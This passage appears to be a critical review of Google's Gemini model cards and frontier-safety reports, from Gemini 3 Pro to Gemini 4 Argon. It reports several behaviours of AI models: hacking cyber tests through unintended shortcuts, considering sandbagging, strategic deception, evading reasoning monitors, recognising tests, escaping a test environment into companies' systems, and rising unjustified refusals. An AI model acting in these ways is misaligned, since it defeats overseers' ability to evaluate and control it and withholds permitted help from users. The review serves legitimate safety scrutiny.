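In a short section on distribution, Google names six products and services through which people can get the model, links to the terms of use, and says the model needs no special hardware or software. Under intended use, Google lists things developers should not build with the model, such as systems for illegal activity, for breaking into other people's services or for spreading misinformation. The April card had no such list, but these are Google's general rules for all its generative AI, so readers learn little about this model from them.

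*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of documentation from five developers, credits Google with detailed sections on training data, architecture, sustainability and safety. It calls OpenAI's safety sections for GPT-5 the most extensive and Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4.5 the most granular. The review overstates the detail on sustainability, where Google repeated its statement about efficient chips and again gave no figure for energy use.

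Google still reports everyday safety scores only as differences from an earlier model. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro broke Google's content rules less often on text prompts (by 10.4 percentage points), but more often on prompts with images (3.1 points) and across several languages (0.2 points). Its tone when refusing improved by 7.9 points. Google also lists a rise of 3.7 for "unjustified refusals" and labels it "non-egregious", as it does the image and multilingual increases. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3*, took the rise to mean that the model had become worse at answering harmless but sensitive questions.

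Google compared Gemini 3 Pro with its immediate predecessor, an improvement on April, when it used a model two generations back. But it still doesn't publish either model's failure rate, so outsiders can't tell how often Gemini 3 Pro breaks the rules.

Google also included some findings from human red-teaming, which the April card lacked. The model met Google's launch requirements on child safety, and the testers found "no egregious concerns" on wider issues, but Google gives no figures for either. The weaknesses it admits to are more serious than those in the April card, which were mostly about excessive caution. Google now says that people can still trick the model into breaking its rules and that it may get worse over long conversations.

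Google compares Gemini 3 Pro's abilities with those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but compares its safety only with that of another Gemini model. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* called Gemini 3 Pro the strongest system on nearly all general benchmarks but said it trailed its rivals on safety, ranking ninth on the newsletter's index of risky behaviour.

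### The rules had changed in September

Google DeepMind had issued version 3.0 of the FSF on 22 September 2025, eight weeks before the launch, and it changed what Google was testing for. A model now reaches the critical capability level (CCL) called Cyber Uplift Level 1 if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Previously, it had to make such attacks ten times cheaper. Google redefined the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) in the same way. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" the definitions to pick out the threats that most need strict controls.

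There is a decent case for this change, since people care about harm, and a cheaper attack does little harm if defenders can still stop it. But a tenfold cut in cost was at least a number that outsiders could argue about. Google does not say how much expected harm counts as severe, and it admits that its own estimates of harm in the weapons domain are "highly uncertain".

Version 3.0 also added a fifth subject, harmful manipulation. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the company now tests each new frontier model for dangerous abilities before its first outside release, and repeats the tests for later versions that are much more capable. Under version 2.0, Google had promised only to test "regularly". Google published the Gemini 3 Pro results on launch day, so it must have finished the tests by then. It has never shown that it did the same for the March version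 of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Domain | Main result | Alert threshold | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate answers, but little that is new or complete enough to help an attacker | Not reached | Not reached |
| Cyberattacks | 11 of 12 older hard challenges; 0 of 13 new ones | Reached | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | More persuasive than flashcards, not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reached | Not reached |
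| Machine-learning research | About double the Gemini 2.5 score on two of five tasks | Not reached | Neither level reached |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges; 1 of 4 stealth challenges | None given | Neither level reached |

### Weapons

Google tested for CBRN risks with multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions, and red-teaming. In the red-teaming, experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage and compared the model's help with what they could find on the web. Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than earlier models on a set of laboratory-skills questions and about the same on a virology test. The experts found its answers accurate but rarely new, and too vague for attackers with low or medium resources to act on. Most of its help was in saving time. The red-teaming covered chemical weapons, on which Google had asked no open-ended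 questions for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold for this domain, and Google could not say whether it had also reached the CCL. Google now reports that later analysis "confirmed that the CCL was not met", but it has not published the analysis. Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert, although it did better than Deep Think on the laboratory questions. Google attributes this to its new framework, which changed what triggers the alert. It calls the framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm" and has kept its safeguards in place.

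Google is counting on attackers to lack practical laboratory skill, which people don't easily pick up from written instructions. Mowshowitz thought this assumption might hold for now but saw no good plan for noticing when it stopped being true. Google cites a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories that could test it directly. In the trial, novices did laboratory work with the help of AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone. Google used the preliminary results in its assessment but published none of them, and they concern the previous model.

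### Cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, Google focused on the 12 hard challenges in its benchmark of attack skills. Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 6, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It solved two of the 11 with shortcuts the designers had not intended. Google counted both because its experts judged that the model could probably have solved them properly. Mowshowitz found the shortcuts more troubling than Google did, because the model had in effect hacked the test itself.

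Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each challenge and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100, so the number of attempts does not explain the jump. But Gemini 3 Pro had more steps per attempt and extra tools, including web search. Google warns that the results are not directly comparable, and says it would rather measure new models accurately than keep old conditions. That is the right priority for safety, although it means nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

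A score of 11 out of 12 leaves the old benchmark almost useless for showing that a model is safe. Google had expected this and built 13 harder challenges, each a simulated attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish. Based on these "preliminary" results, Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL.

This is the weakest step in the document. The CCL is about how much a model helps people carry out attacks, and failing to complete a whole attack alone shows only that the model can't replace the attacker. Google itself reasons that partly automating the key skills is enough to help an attacker, and Gemini 3 Pro had just solved nearly every hard test of those skills. To rule out large uplift, Google would need to report how far the model got in the new challenges or how much faster people worked with its help, but it reports neither. Google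 does say it asked experts to estimate the cost of each phase of more than ten major attacks and how far AI could reduce it. Those estimates would be close to the right evidence, but Google leaves them out.

Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, argued that Gemini 3 Pro may have reached the cyber CCL as Google defined it in February, and avoided it only because of the September revision. The published results can't confirm this or rule it out, since they include no estimate of cost. Mowshowitz believed that the model probably gave attackers substantial help and that Google was downplaying it.

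### Manipulation

Google measured persuasion in an experiment with 610 people in the UK. Some talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a position and given manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments. Google compared how many people changed their views, donated to a related cause or signed a petition. Gemini 3 Pro outperformed the flashcards on most measures, but its results did not differ significantly from those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google says the model's results did not come near the alert threshold.

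Google reports the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a change in one group with the odds in the other. Mowshowitz objected that Google gave no underlying rates. An odds ratio of 3.5, roughly the size he quoted, would fit a minor increase, from 1% of people to about 3.4%, or an alarming one, from 40% to 70%. He still praised Google for treating manipulation as a major risk, which other leading companies did not.

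The claim that Gemini 3 Pro was no more persuasive than its predecessor is weakly supported. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled between the two models, but the error bars were too wide for the study to detect a real difference. They thought the new model was most likely more persuasive. This applies only to changing beliefs, since the new model did worse than the old one at getting people to act.

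Google also measured how often the model tried to manipulate people. Gemini 3 Pro did so more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when Google had told it only to help someone reach a decision, but Google doesn't say how much more often. Kowal and colleagues, who work with the research group FAR.AI, tested whether models would try to persuade someone of plainly harmful ideas, including terrorism and the abuse of children. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, against 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and under 10% for the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to about 25% when they set it to reason for longer. Outside testers working for Google had sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and found a "low" rate of overtly harmful answers. Both findings can be true because the result depends heavily on what the prompts ask for. Google published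 neither its testers' prompts nor the rate they found.

### Machine-learning research

Google again used five tasks from RE-Bench and counted the best of 16 two-hour attempts. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the other three. Google judged its overall score "substantially below the alert threshold" but gave neither number in the text. Its chart did include human experts' scores. By Mowshowitz's reading, the model now beat people on two of the five tasks and came close on a third, in a quarter of the time. He still agreed that it was not near a dangerous level, and Google sets this threshold above human performance.

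There are two CCLs here. A model reaches the automation level if it can fully do the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at a similar cost, and RE-Bench is a sensible early check for that. A model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates. That depends on what has happened inside Google's laboratories, but Google relied on a benchmark, reasoning that a model this far from automating research couldn't be speeding it up much. It could have reported how its researchers were using the model and whether they were getting more done.

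### Misalignment

Google calls its work on misalignment exploratory and sets no rule for which risks it would accept. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on the stealth and situational-awareness challenges it had used for Gemini 2.5, and the model scored lower than its predecessors on some of them. Google refers to five stealth challenges in one place and four in another, but reports results for four. It concludes that the model lacks the skills to seriously undermine human control.

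A safety argument of this type depends on the model doing its best in the tests. Google looked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly to avoid attention, and found none. But it found transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro realised that it was in an artificial environment. In one, the model considered sandbagging some of its tasks to avoid being caught, then decided against it. Google quoted several of these transcripts word for word, which was more direct evidence than it gave in most other parts of the document. It also found that 99.98% of the model's written reasoning appeared comprehensible, though Mowshowitz noted that readable reasoning may not honestly describe how the model reached its answer.

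In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues reviewed the same kind of public argument from Google DeepMind, that a model cannot scheme because it lacks the ability. They found new concerns serious enough to affect how far the argument applies.

### Outside testers, safeguards and the decision to release

Google summarises outside testers' findings for every domain, which it had not done in the 2.5 Pro card. The testers judged that the model saved trained users time in chemistry and biology but did little for untrained ones. In cybersecurity, it was faster than people at some well-defined tasks and weaker on hard ones. It was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, but not reliably good at it. The testers also found that it showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited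 circumstances". Google did not have to publish that last finding and deserves credit for doing so. Google's own experts replied that the deception might affect users but was very unlikely to cause severe harm.

In the weapons section, Google says the outside results are consistent with its own. That isn't obvious for radiological and nuclear risks, where the outside testers rated the potential for misuse "moderate", the second of four levels, while Google's experts found "minimal" uplift over the web. The two groups may have been measuring different things.

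Google names none of these testers in the FSF report. Hassabis and colleagues name some in the launch post: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had "early access", and the companies Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. They refer readers to the model card for more information, but the card doesn't mention outside testing. Early access was a real change, because the British government had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. But Google doesn't say how early the access was or which findings came from UK AISI. All the outside testing was on an earlier version of the model, which Google says was not materially different from the final one.

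Google applied extra safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse as a precaution. These "may include" filters on user requests, further training, and checks on the model's inputs and outputs. The model should refuse concrete help with an attack but still explain what a textbook would. Google says its teams keep trying to break these safeguards, but it doesn't say how often they succeed.

Google approved the release because it found that the model had reached no critical capability level (CCL). It also relied on this finding in its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which covers a smaller model. Google says only that the decision went through its "internal decision making processes", whereas in the April card it named the council that decided.

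### Could an outsider check the conclusions?

Google does not give a numerical alert threshold in any domain. Gemini 2.5 Pro met the cyber threshold by solving 6 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro by solving 11, so the threshold is at or below 6. Google has not published a score for the critical capability level (CCL) above it. Google says a group of experts decides after looking at the results.

Google explains more clearly than before how it got the best performance out of the model. It lists the tools, the number of attempts and how the software around the model handled errors. It gives the limit on steps per attempt for the older models but not for Gemini 3 Pro, and it doesn't say whether the model's safeguards were active during the tests. If they were, some low scores might be due to refusals.

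*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, lists 28 things that a developer should report about its chemistry and biology benchmarks. Nobody seems to have published a STREAM score for Gemini 3 Pro, but the main items are easy to compare with its multiple-choice section.

| STREAM item | Gemini 3 Pro FSF report |
|---|---|
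| Threat that the test is relevant to | Yes, in general terms |
| Result that would rule a danger in or out | No |
| Example question and answer | No |
| Type of question and scoring | Yes |
| Exact model version | Partly: a chart shows the final version, but Google ran its full set of tests on an earlier one |
| Safeguards active during the test | No |
| Comparison with people | No, only with other Gemini models |
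| Evidence that would overturn the conclusion | No |
| Time allowed to interpret results before release | No |

The checklist assesses how well a developer reports its benchmarks, but not the quality of the tests. It also leaves out the red-teaming on which Google mostly bases its conclusion about weapons. Some of the gaps would be easy to fill because human scores already exist for several of these tests.

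McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when details are too sensitive to publish, the developer share them with an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and print that body's statement alongside the developer's own results. Google gave UK AISI early access to Gemini 3 Pro but published no statement from the institute in either document.

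## Did the releases after Gemini 3 Pro keep to that standard?

Google kept publishing model cards promptly after Gemini 3 Pro, but for about nine months it published no other full report on frontier safety. From December 2025 to July 2026 it released at least seven more versions of Gemini. It reported a complete set of frontier tests for only one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and condensed the results into a two-page table. Google published separate reports again for Gemini 3.7 Flash, in late August or the first days of September 2026, and for Gemini 4 Argon in October.

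| Release | Released | Card's date | Days between | Frontier tests on that version | Separate report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | December 2025 | No card | – | None published | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 0 | None; Google relied on 3 Pro | None |
| Deep Think upgrade | February 2026 | No card | – | Probably those of 3.1 Pro | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 | All five domains | None |
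| Gemini 3.5 Flash | About 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | About 0 | Cyber only; otherwise 3.1 Pro | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | About 21 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | About 0 | None reported; Google relied on 3.1 Pro | None |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | About 21 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | About 0 | Cyber only; otherwise 3.1 Pro | None |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 13 August 2026 | 0 | All domains | Yes, 2 to 21 days after release |
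| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 0 | None reported; Google relied on 3.7 Flash | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, to selected partners | 13 October 2026 | 13 at most | All domains | Yes, October 2026 |

Google doesn't label the models experimental, preview or generally available in the cards from Gemini 3 Flash to 3.8 Flash. It had given the release label as its reason for delaying the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card, but by 2026 the label no longer seems to have affected when a card came out.

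### Why the dates are hard to check

The text of Google's recent model cards gives only the month of publication, though the web pages are sometimes more exact. For example, the card for a robotics model has "Published 30 July 2026" at the top of the page but only "Published: July 2026" in the text below (Google DeepMind, 2026). The Google DeepMind index of model cards gives one full date for each recent card, always labelled "Updated", so a reader can't tell whether a card is the first version or a later revision.

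The index date doesn't always change when a card does, either. A copy of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) stored on 15 August ends with a promise that the frontier safety report "will be published shortly". By 3 September Google DeepMind had replaced the promise with a link and added two mentions of the model's skill with video. But an edition of the index with entries up to 5 November still dated the card 13 August, which suggests that the card first appeared that day. Google's launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*, linked to the card and put the release three weeks after that of 3.6 Flash, which agrees with the index dates for the two models.

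Two cards also contain timestamps that Google probably left in by accident. A link copied from a browser can carry a tracking code that records when someone opened the page, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) each contain one. The code in the 3.1 Pro card dates from 16:17 UTC on 19 February, the card's date in the index, so Google cannot have finished this edition before that afternoon. The code in the 3.5 Flash card dates from 16:24 UTC on 15 May, so Google was probably drafting the card four days before its index date. Both times are consistent with Google writing the cards for the launch, which it had not done for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

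Outside records of the cards are incomplete. ConductAtlas (2026), which logs changes to companies' documents, compared the 3.1 Pro card as it stood on 6 July and 7 August and found one difference, in a list of links to other cards. For earlier months, readers depend on whatever copies people happened to save.

### Deep Think lost its card

Google published a card with full frontier results for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on the day of its release in August 2025. The Google DeepMind index has no card for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which Google held back in November for extra safety testing and released in December, or for its February 2026 upgrade. Apart from two sentences added to the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google seems to have published no safety results for the December version.

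The February upgrade fared better. That month, Google ran most of its frontier tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode. If the upgrade used the same underlying model, as the timing suggests, its users had test results within weeks.

Google could argue that Deep Think is a way of running a model that already has a card, and its own results on cyberattacks support that. Google DeepMind found that, after accounting for the cost of the extra computing, 3.1 Pro did considerably worse on the cyber tests with Deep Think than without it. Even with large amounts of computing, the results did not suggest greater ability. But in 2025 Google had tested Deep Think in full because it found "exceptional differences" from the ordinary model, and Deep Think then set off the alert for weapons. Readers of the December 2025 documents could not tell whether Gemini 3 Deep Think would have done the same.

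### Gemini 3.1 Pro: complete tests in two pages

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the fairest comparison with Gemini 3 Pro, since Google described it as its most advanced model for complex tasks and tested it in all five domains. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached no critical capability level (CCL) and only one alert threshold, for cyberattacks, which Gemini 3 Pro had already crossed. For more detail it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report, which explains Google's testing methods but covers an older model. On 29 July 2026, the framework page on the Google DeepMind site still offered the "full results from our evaluations" and listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report.

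In the long Gemini 3 Pro report, Google called the model's score on machine-learning research "substantially below the alert threshold" but didn't give the score in the text. The short table in the 3.1 Pro card gives the scores of both models, 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 1 is the level of a good human solution. On one task, speeding up a program for fine-tuning a language model, the human solution cut the running time from 300 seconds to 94, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cut it to 47. Google now describes the average score as "beneath" the threshold, no longer "substantially below" it. The threshold must be above 1.27, but Google still doesn't give its value.

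The cyber result is much harder to interpret. Google reports "an increase in cyber capabilities" over Gemini 3 Pro but gives no counts. Gemini 3 Pro had already solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges on the older benchmark, which left almost no room for improvement there. Most of the gain must have come either on the 13 tougher challenges, of which Gemini 3 Pro had completed none, or on a test that Google doesn't name. Google's case in November for placing Gemini 3 Pro below the CCL rested largely on its failure to complete any of the tougher challenges. If 3.1 Pro completed even two or three of them, Google needed a new argument for placing it below the CCL, but the card states only that the model does not provide the necessary level of uplift.

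In the misalignment tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always solved three situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Judging by their names, these concern the model's own output limit, the size of its context window and how often someone oversees it. Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of the 11 situational-awareness challenges. Google gives no total for 3.1 Pro, but calls its performance on the rest "inconsistent" and concludes that it did not reach the alert threshold. The Gemini 3 Pro report had no such threshold, and Google doesn't explain where it has now set it.

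For manipulation, Google reports the largest effect it measured on people's beliefs, an odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and again doesn't publish the underlying rates. It doesn't mention outside testers, although it summarised their findings in every domain for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Clearing Flash models on the strength of other models

Google mostly inferred the safety of its smaller Flash models from tests of Pro models. It cleared Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 by arguing, as it had for 2.5 Flash that June, that a model weaker than a Pro model below every CCL was unlikely to reach one itself. The 3 Flash card did not mention that Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the cyber alert threshold, and the 2.5 Flash card had left out the same fact about 2.5 Pro.

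From May 2026 Google changed its argument, because it could no longer easily claim that Flash was the weaker model. Google DeepMind wrote that 3.1 Pro was still its "most generally capable model" and that 3.5 Flash, though it excelled at coding and agentic tasks, brought no material increase in the abilities that the Frontier Safety Framework covers. Since earlier models in the series had set off the cyber alert, Google ran extra cyber tests on 3.5 Flash and found it below the CCL, but gave no scores.

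Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) uses almost the same words, and its own benchmark table makes them difficult to accept. Gemini 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on all ten results in the table. Some of the gaps are large:

| Benchmark | 3.1 Pro | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long software projects) | 12% | 37% | 49% |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 42.6% | 49.7% | 63.9% |
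| GDPVal-AA (knowledge work, Elo rating) | 965 | 1349 | 1421 |

One of the framework's domains is machine-learning research, and 3.6 Flash scored 50% higher than 3.1 Pro on a test of machine-learning engineering. Google may still have been right that the model was far from the CCL, which concerns speeding up AI progress as a whole. But its claim of "no material increase" in machine-learning research needed an argument, and Google gave none. It also reported no tests of 3.6 Flash on the benchmark it normally uses for this domain.

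The inference was more reasonable for biology, because the table doesn't cover biology and small models usually know less than large ones. Three weeks later, Google's next model gave reason to doubt that inference too.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), which has the same index date as the 3.6 Flash card, makes the inference without any extra cyber tests. Flash-Lite is Google's cheap model for translation and sorting. It was clearly weaker than 3.1 Pro at working in a computer terminal, scoring 54.0% against 73.8%, though the two tied at 54.2% on one coding benchmark. Google's reasoning is probably sound here.

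### Gemini 3.7 Flash and the weapons alert

Google built Gemini 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash and released it in August 2026. This time it ran frontier tests on the model itself, under version 3.1 of its framework, dated 17 April, which introduced tracked capability levels (TCLs). As the newsletter frontierrisk explained in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, TCLs prompt Google to assess and reduce a risk once it becomes significant, before a model reaches a CCL.

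The model set off two alerts, one for cyberattacks and one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google had last reported a CBRN alert a year earlier, for 2.5 Deep Think, which it sold only to its highest-paying subscribers. Google DeepMind writes that some of its experts got the model to give accurate, usable information for every stage of an attack in both scenarios they tried. Google still placed the model below the CCL because the average red-teaming scores were "modest" and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

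The second reason is stronger. The CCL is about helping people with few or moderate resources, and they gain less from a model if they need an expert's knowledge to ask it the right questions. The average is weaker evidence because it can look modest even if a few testers succeed completely, and an attacker needs only one success and can try many times. Google doesn't report the scores, the number of experts or the number of successes, so readers can't tell which reason mattered more.

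In the same table, Google ruled out the weapons TCL "with reasonable confidence" because the model lacks the depth to complete the attacks Google considers a priority. This is puzzling. A TCL is meant to come before a CCL, so a model close enough to the CCL to set off its alert should already have reached the TCL. The two levels may refer to different attacks or attackers, but Google doesn't explain this in the card.

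The alert also raises doubts about Google's clearance of 3.6 Flash. In July, Google cleared that model for biology because 3.1 Pro had stayed below the weapons alert in February. By the index dates, 3.7 Flash, which is built on 3.6 Flash, crossed that alert 23 days later. Either the ability appeared in those three weeks, or 3.6 Flash was already close to the alert and Google had not tested it. Google's benchmarks favour the second explanation, because 3.7 Flash scored only modestly higher than 3.6 Flash on LABBench2, a set of biology research tasks (82.1% against 76.1%). The new framework may also have lowered the bar for an alert, which would excuse Google's judgment in July but not its failure to test 3.6 Flash.

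In the card, Google promised a separate frontier safety report, which it published sometime between 15 August and 3 September. Unlike with Gemini 2.5 Pro, users had the main conclusions on launch day, but they waited between two days and three weeks for the supporting evidence.

### Gemini 3.8 Flash rested on 3.7

Google released its next model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 2 September, 20 days after 3.7 Flash. In *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026), Google says it is confident that the model has reached no tracked or critical level, because 3.7 Flash had reached none and 3.8 Flash has no "meaningful new capabilities" in the relevant domains. Google does not mention the two alerts there.

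The alerts matter because Google's safety buffer, which Google DeepMind invoked again in February, covers later models only if the tested model stayed below the alert threshold. Gemini 3.7 Flash had crossed the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, so the buffer did not cover 3.8 Flash in either domain. Google had recognised this limit in May and July and run extra cyber tests, but it reports none for 3.8 Flash.

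Google refers to "assessments" that found no material gain, and these may have included such tests. If the two models are equal in these domains, the conclusion follows without the buffer. But in the same card, Google advertises "performance advancements across software engineering", a skill that attackers also use. 3.8 Flash was also available to more people. In the Gemini app, Google had limited 3.7 Flash to Spark, an agent for paying subscribers, but it put 3.8 Flash in the app generally and in AI Mode, its search assistant.

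### Cards that lean on other cards

Most of the text in these cards refers the reader to another card. For its training data, the 3.8 Flash card leads back through the cards for 3.7 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash to that of Gemini 3 Pro, the only one with a description. Google wrote that description in November 2025 but gives March 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for the models released from July onwards, so those models learned from material that did not yet exist when Google described their training data.

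The method saves work, and it saves readers time when Google has not changed a feature. It can also carry mistakes from one card to the next. A footnote below the safety scores for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash lists Gemini 3 Flash as the comparison model, although the columns compare each model with its immediate predecessor. The 3.1 Pro card has a similar leftover reference to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google still reports everyday safety only as differences between models, though since July 2026 it has at least labelled them as percentage points. Because each new Flash model has a new baseline, the series is easy to describe favourably:

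| Change in violations or refusals, in points (lower is better) | 3.5 vs 3 Flash | 3.6 vs 3.5 | 3.7 vs 3.6 | 3.8 vs 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | −3.9 | −1.35 | +1.17 | −0.4 |
| Several languages | −2.6 | −5.45 | −0.48 | +5.4 |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.8 | +0.25 | +0.84 | +1.1 |

Violations across several languages fell by 5.45 points with 3.6 Flash, and Google DeepMind wrote that the model "outperforms" its predecessor. They rose by 5.4 points with 3.8 Flash, and Google DeepMind wrote that performance had "regressed slightly" and that the two models were similar overall. Google warns that it keeps revising its tests and that scores in different cards aren't comparable. But if the two changes are roughly on the same scale, 3.8 Flash reversed nearly all of 3.6 Flash's improvement for people who don't write in English. Unjustified refusals rose in all four cards, and each time Google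 called them low or "non-egregious".

### The test of May 2026

In September 2026, after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. According to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, the newspaper had reported that the models escaped from Google's test environment.

None of the cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash or 3.8 Flash mentions the incident. Google may have finished the 3.5 Flash card before it happened. The other four came out in July, August and early September. Whether Google should have included it in them depends partly on when it found out. It also depends on which model was involved, since a model card describes one model and a company might reasonably leave out an accident with a different one. But Google had no other regular publication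 in which to report the incident, because it had dropped its promise of periodic reports on dangerous capabilities in May 2025.

The omission is most awkward in the 3.7 Flash card, where Google DeepMind reports that the model can recognise when it is in a test but "cannot successfully bypass testing restrictions". This finding covers one model on one set of challenges, and nothing published shows that it was wrong. But a reader in August would have judged it differently knowing that another Gemini model had got out of a test three months before.

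### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) described it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*, Google at first gave it only to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme, with paying developers and Ultra subscribers to follow. Google also said it was taking part in the US government's "voluntary process for pre-release model access". It had never said whether the US government received anything for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

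The index dates the Gemini 4 Argon model card 13 October. Google published a post on the model's safety the same day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The card and the long report probably appeared then too, but the index doesn't rule out an earlier edition of the card. If the card was new, Argon's first outside users had the model for up to 13 days before Google published its documents.

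That gap is easier to defend than the one in 2025. Argon's first release really was limited, as Tulsee Doshi had claimed of the experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google restricted the model because it was good at finding and fixing security flaws, so for two weeks the people best placed to misuse it were using a version that outsiders knew little about. Google would presumably reply that it had chosen those people because they were trustworthy.

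Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long, compared with 25 for the Gemini 3 Pro FSF report, and several of its chapters address gaps in the earlier report. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google used a benchmark of short tasks to judge whether the model was speeding up AI research. For Argon, it assessed the research itself and found no significant acceleration of the whole process, although some components "are getting automated" with people still involved. Google had not said how often people got past Gemini 3 Pro's safeguards. The Argon report has eight pages on how much misuse the safeguards cover and how well they resist attempts to break them. It also has a section on outside testing for each of the three misuse domains.

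The main assessment devotes 15 pages to manipulation, 12 to weapons and 7 to cyberattacks. This allocation is odd because cyberattacks are the domain in which Google considered the model risky enough to restrict, though a separate section on safeguards against cyber misuse partly makes up for it. Two other parts are relevant to the kind of failure that occurred in May. One describes how Google monitors and blocks the model's own actions, and the other examines cheating and "overreach".

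In his review, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the combination of a compact 14-page card and an enormous report, but he found the report frustrating to read. He often came across scores with "no way to tell what they meant". He also accused Google of comparing Argon with 3.8 Flash in some places and 3.1 Pro in others so that Argon always came out ahead. He thought the clearest case was sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear.

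If Mowshowitz is right about the comparisons, the fault is worse than in the Flash cards, where Google at least always compared against the immediate predecessor. Readers would also have to check the baseline for each result before drawing conclusions from it, and few people will read the whole document.

He was fairly calm about the substance. Argon resisted hidden instructions very well and invented facts less often than earlier models, and he saw nothing to suggest an immediate catastrophe. Two findings make the safety results less certain. Argon recognised tests much more often than earlier models, and the evidence was mixed on how much this affected the results. It could also often get around monitoring of its written reasoning when it had a motive to, though this hurt its performance on hard tasks. In one passage, Argon decided against tampering with a compiler, the program that turns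 source code into software, because doing so would make it a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. The decision was right, but the reasoning suggests that a model may behave better when it expects an audience.

Mowshowitz also reports that in the card's summary of the frontier tests, Google "cannot rule out various thresholds". For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had answered "not reached" for every CCL. Its less certain answer for Argon is consistent with the slow release and resembles Google's position on Deep Think and the weapons CCL in August 2025.

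Google Cloud's list of models also names Gemini 4 Carbon, but the model-card index had no entry for it in the edition whose latest date is 5 November 2026. This doesn't show that the card was late, because Carbon's release date is unclear and Google has usually added models to the index when it released them.

### How outside raters measure this

Independent ratings are a rough check on whether Google's documents improved relative to its rivals'. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. One of its July 2025 sheets, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, compares which dangerous abilities each company tested for, how detailed its published results were, and how many pages it devoted to them. Among Google's tests of deceptive alignment, the institute counted five on stealth and seven on situational awareness, which Google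 covered on two pages of the model card and in a separate technical paper. Anthropic's card for its Opus and Sonnet models had 122 pages, with 36 on frontier risks.

Page count is a crude measure, but it is hard to dispute and reflects real differences. By that measure, the two pages on Gemini 3.1 Pro would do badly, and Argon's 217 would do better than Anthropic's 122. But Mowshowitz's complaint shows that a long report can still leave a reader unable to interpret its scores.

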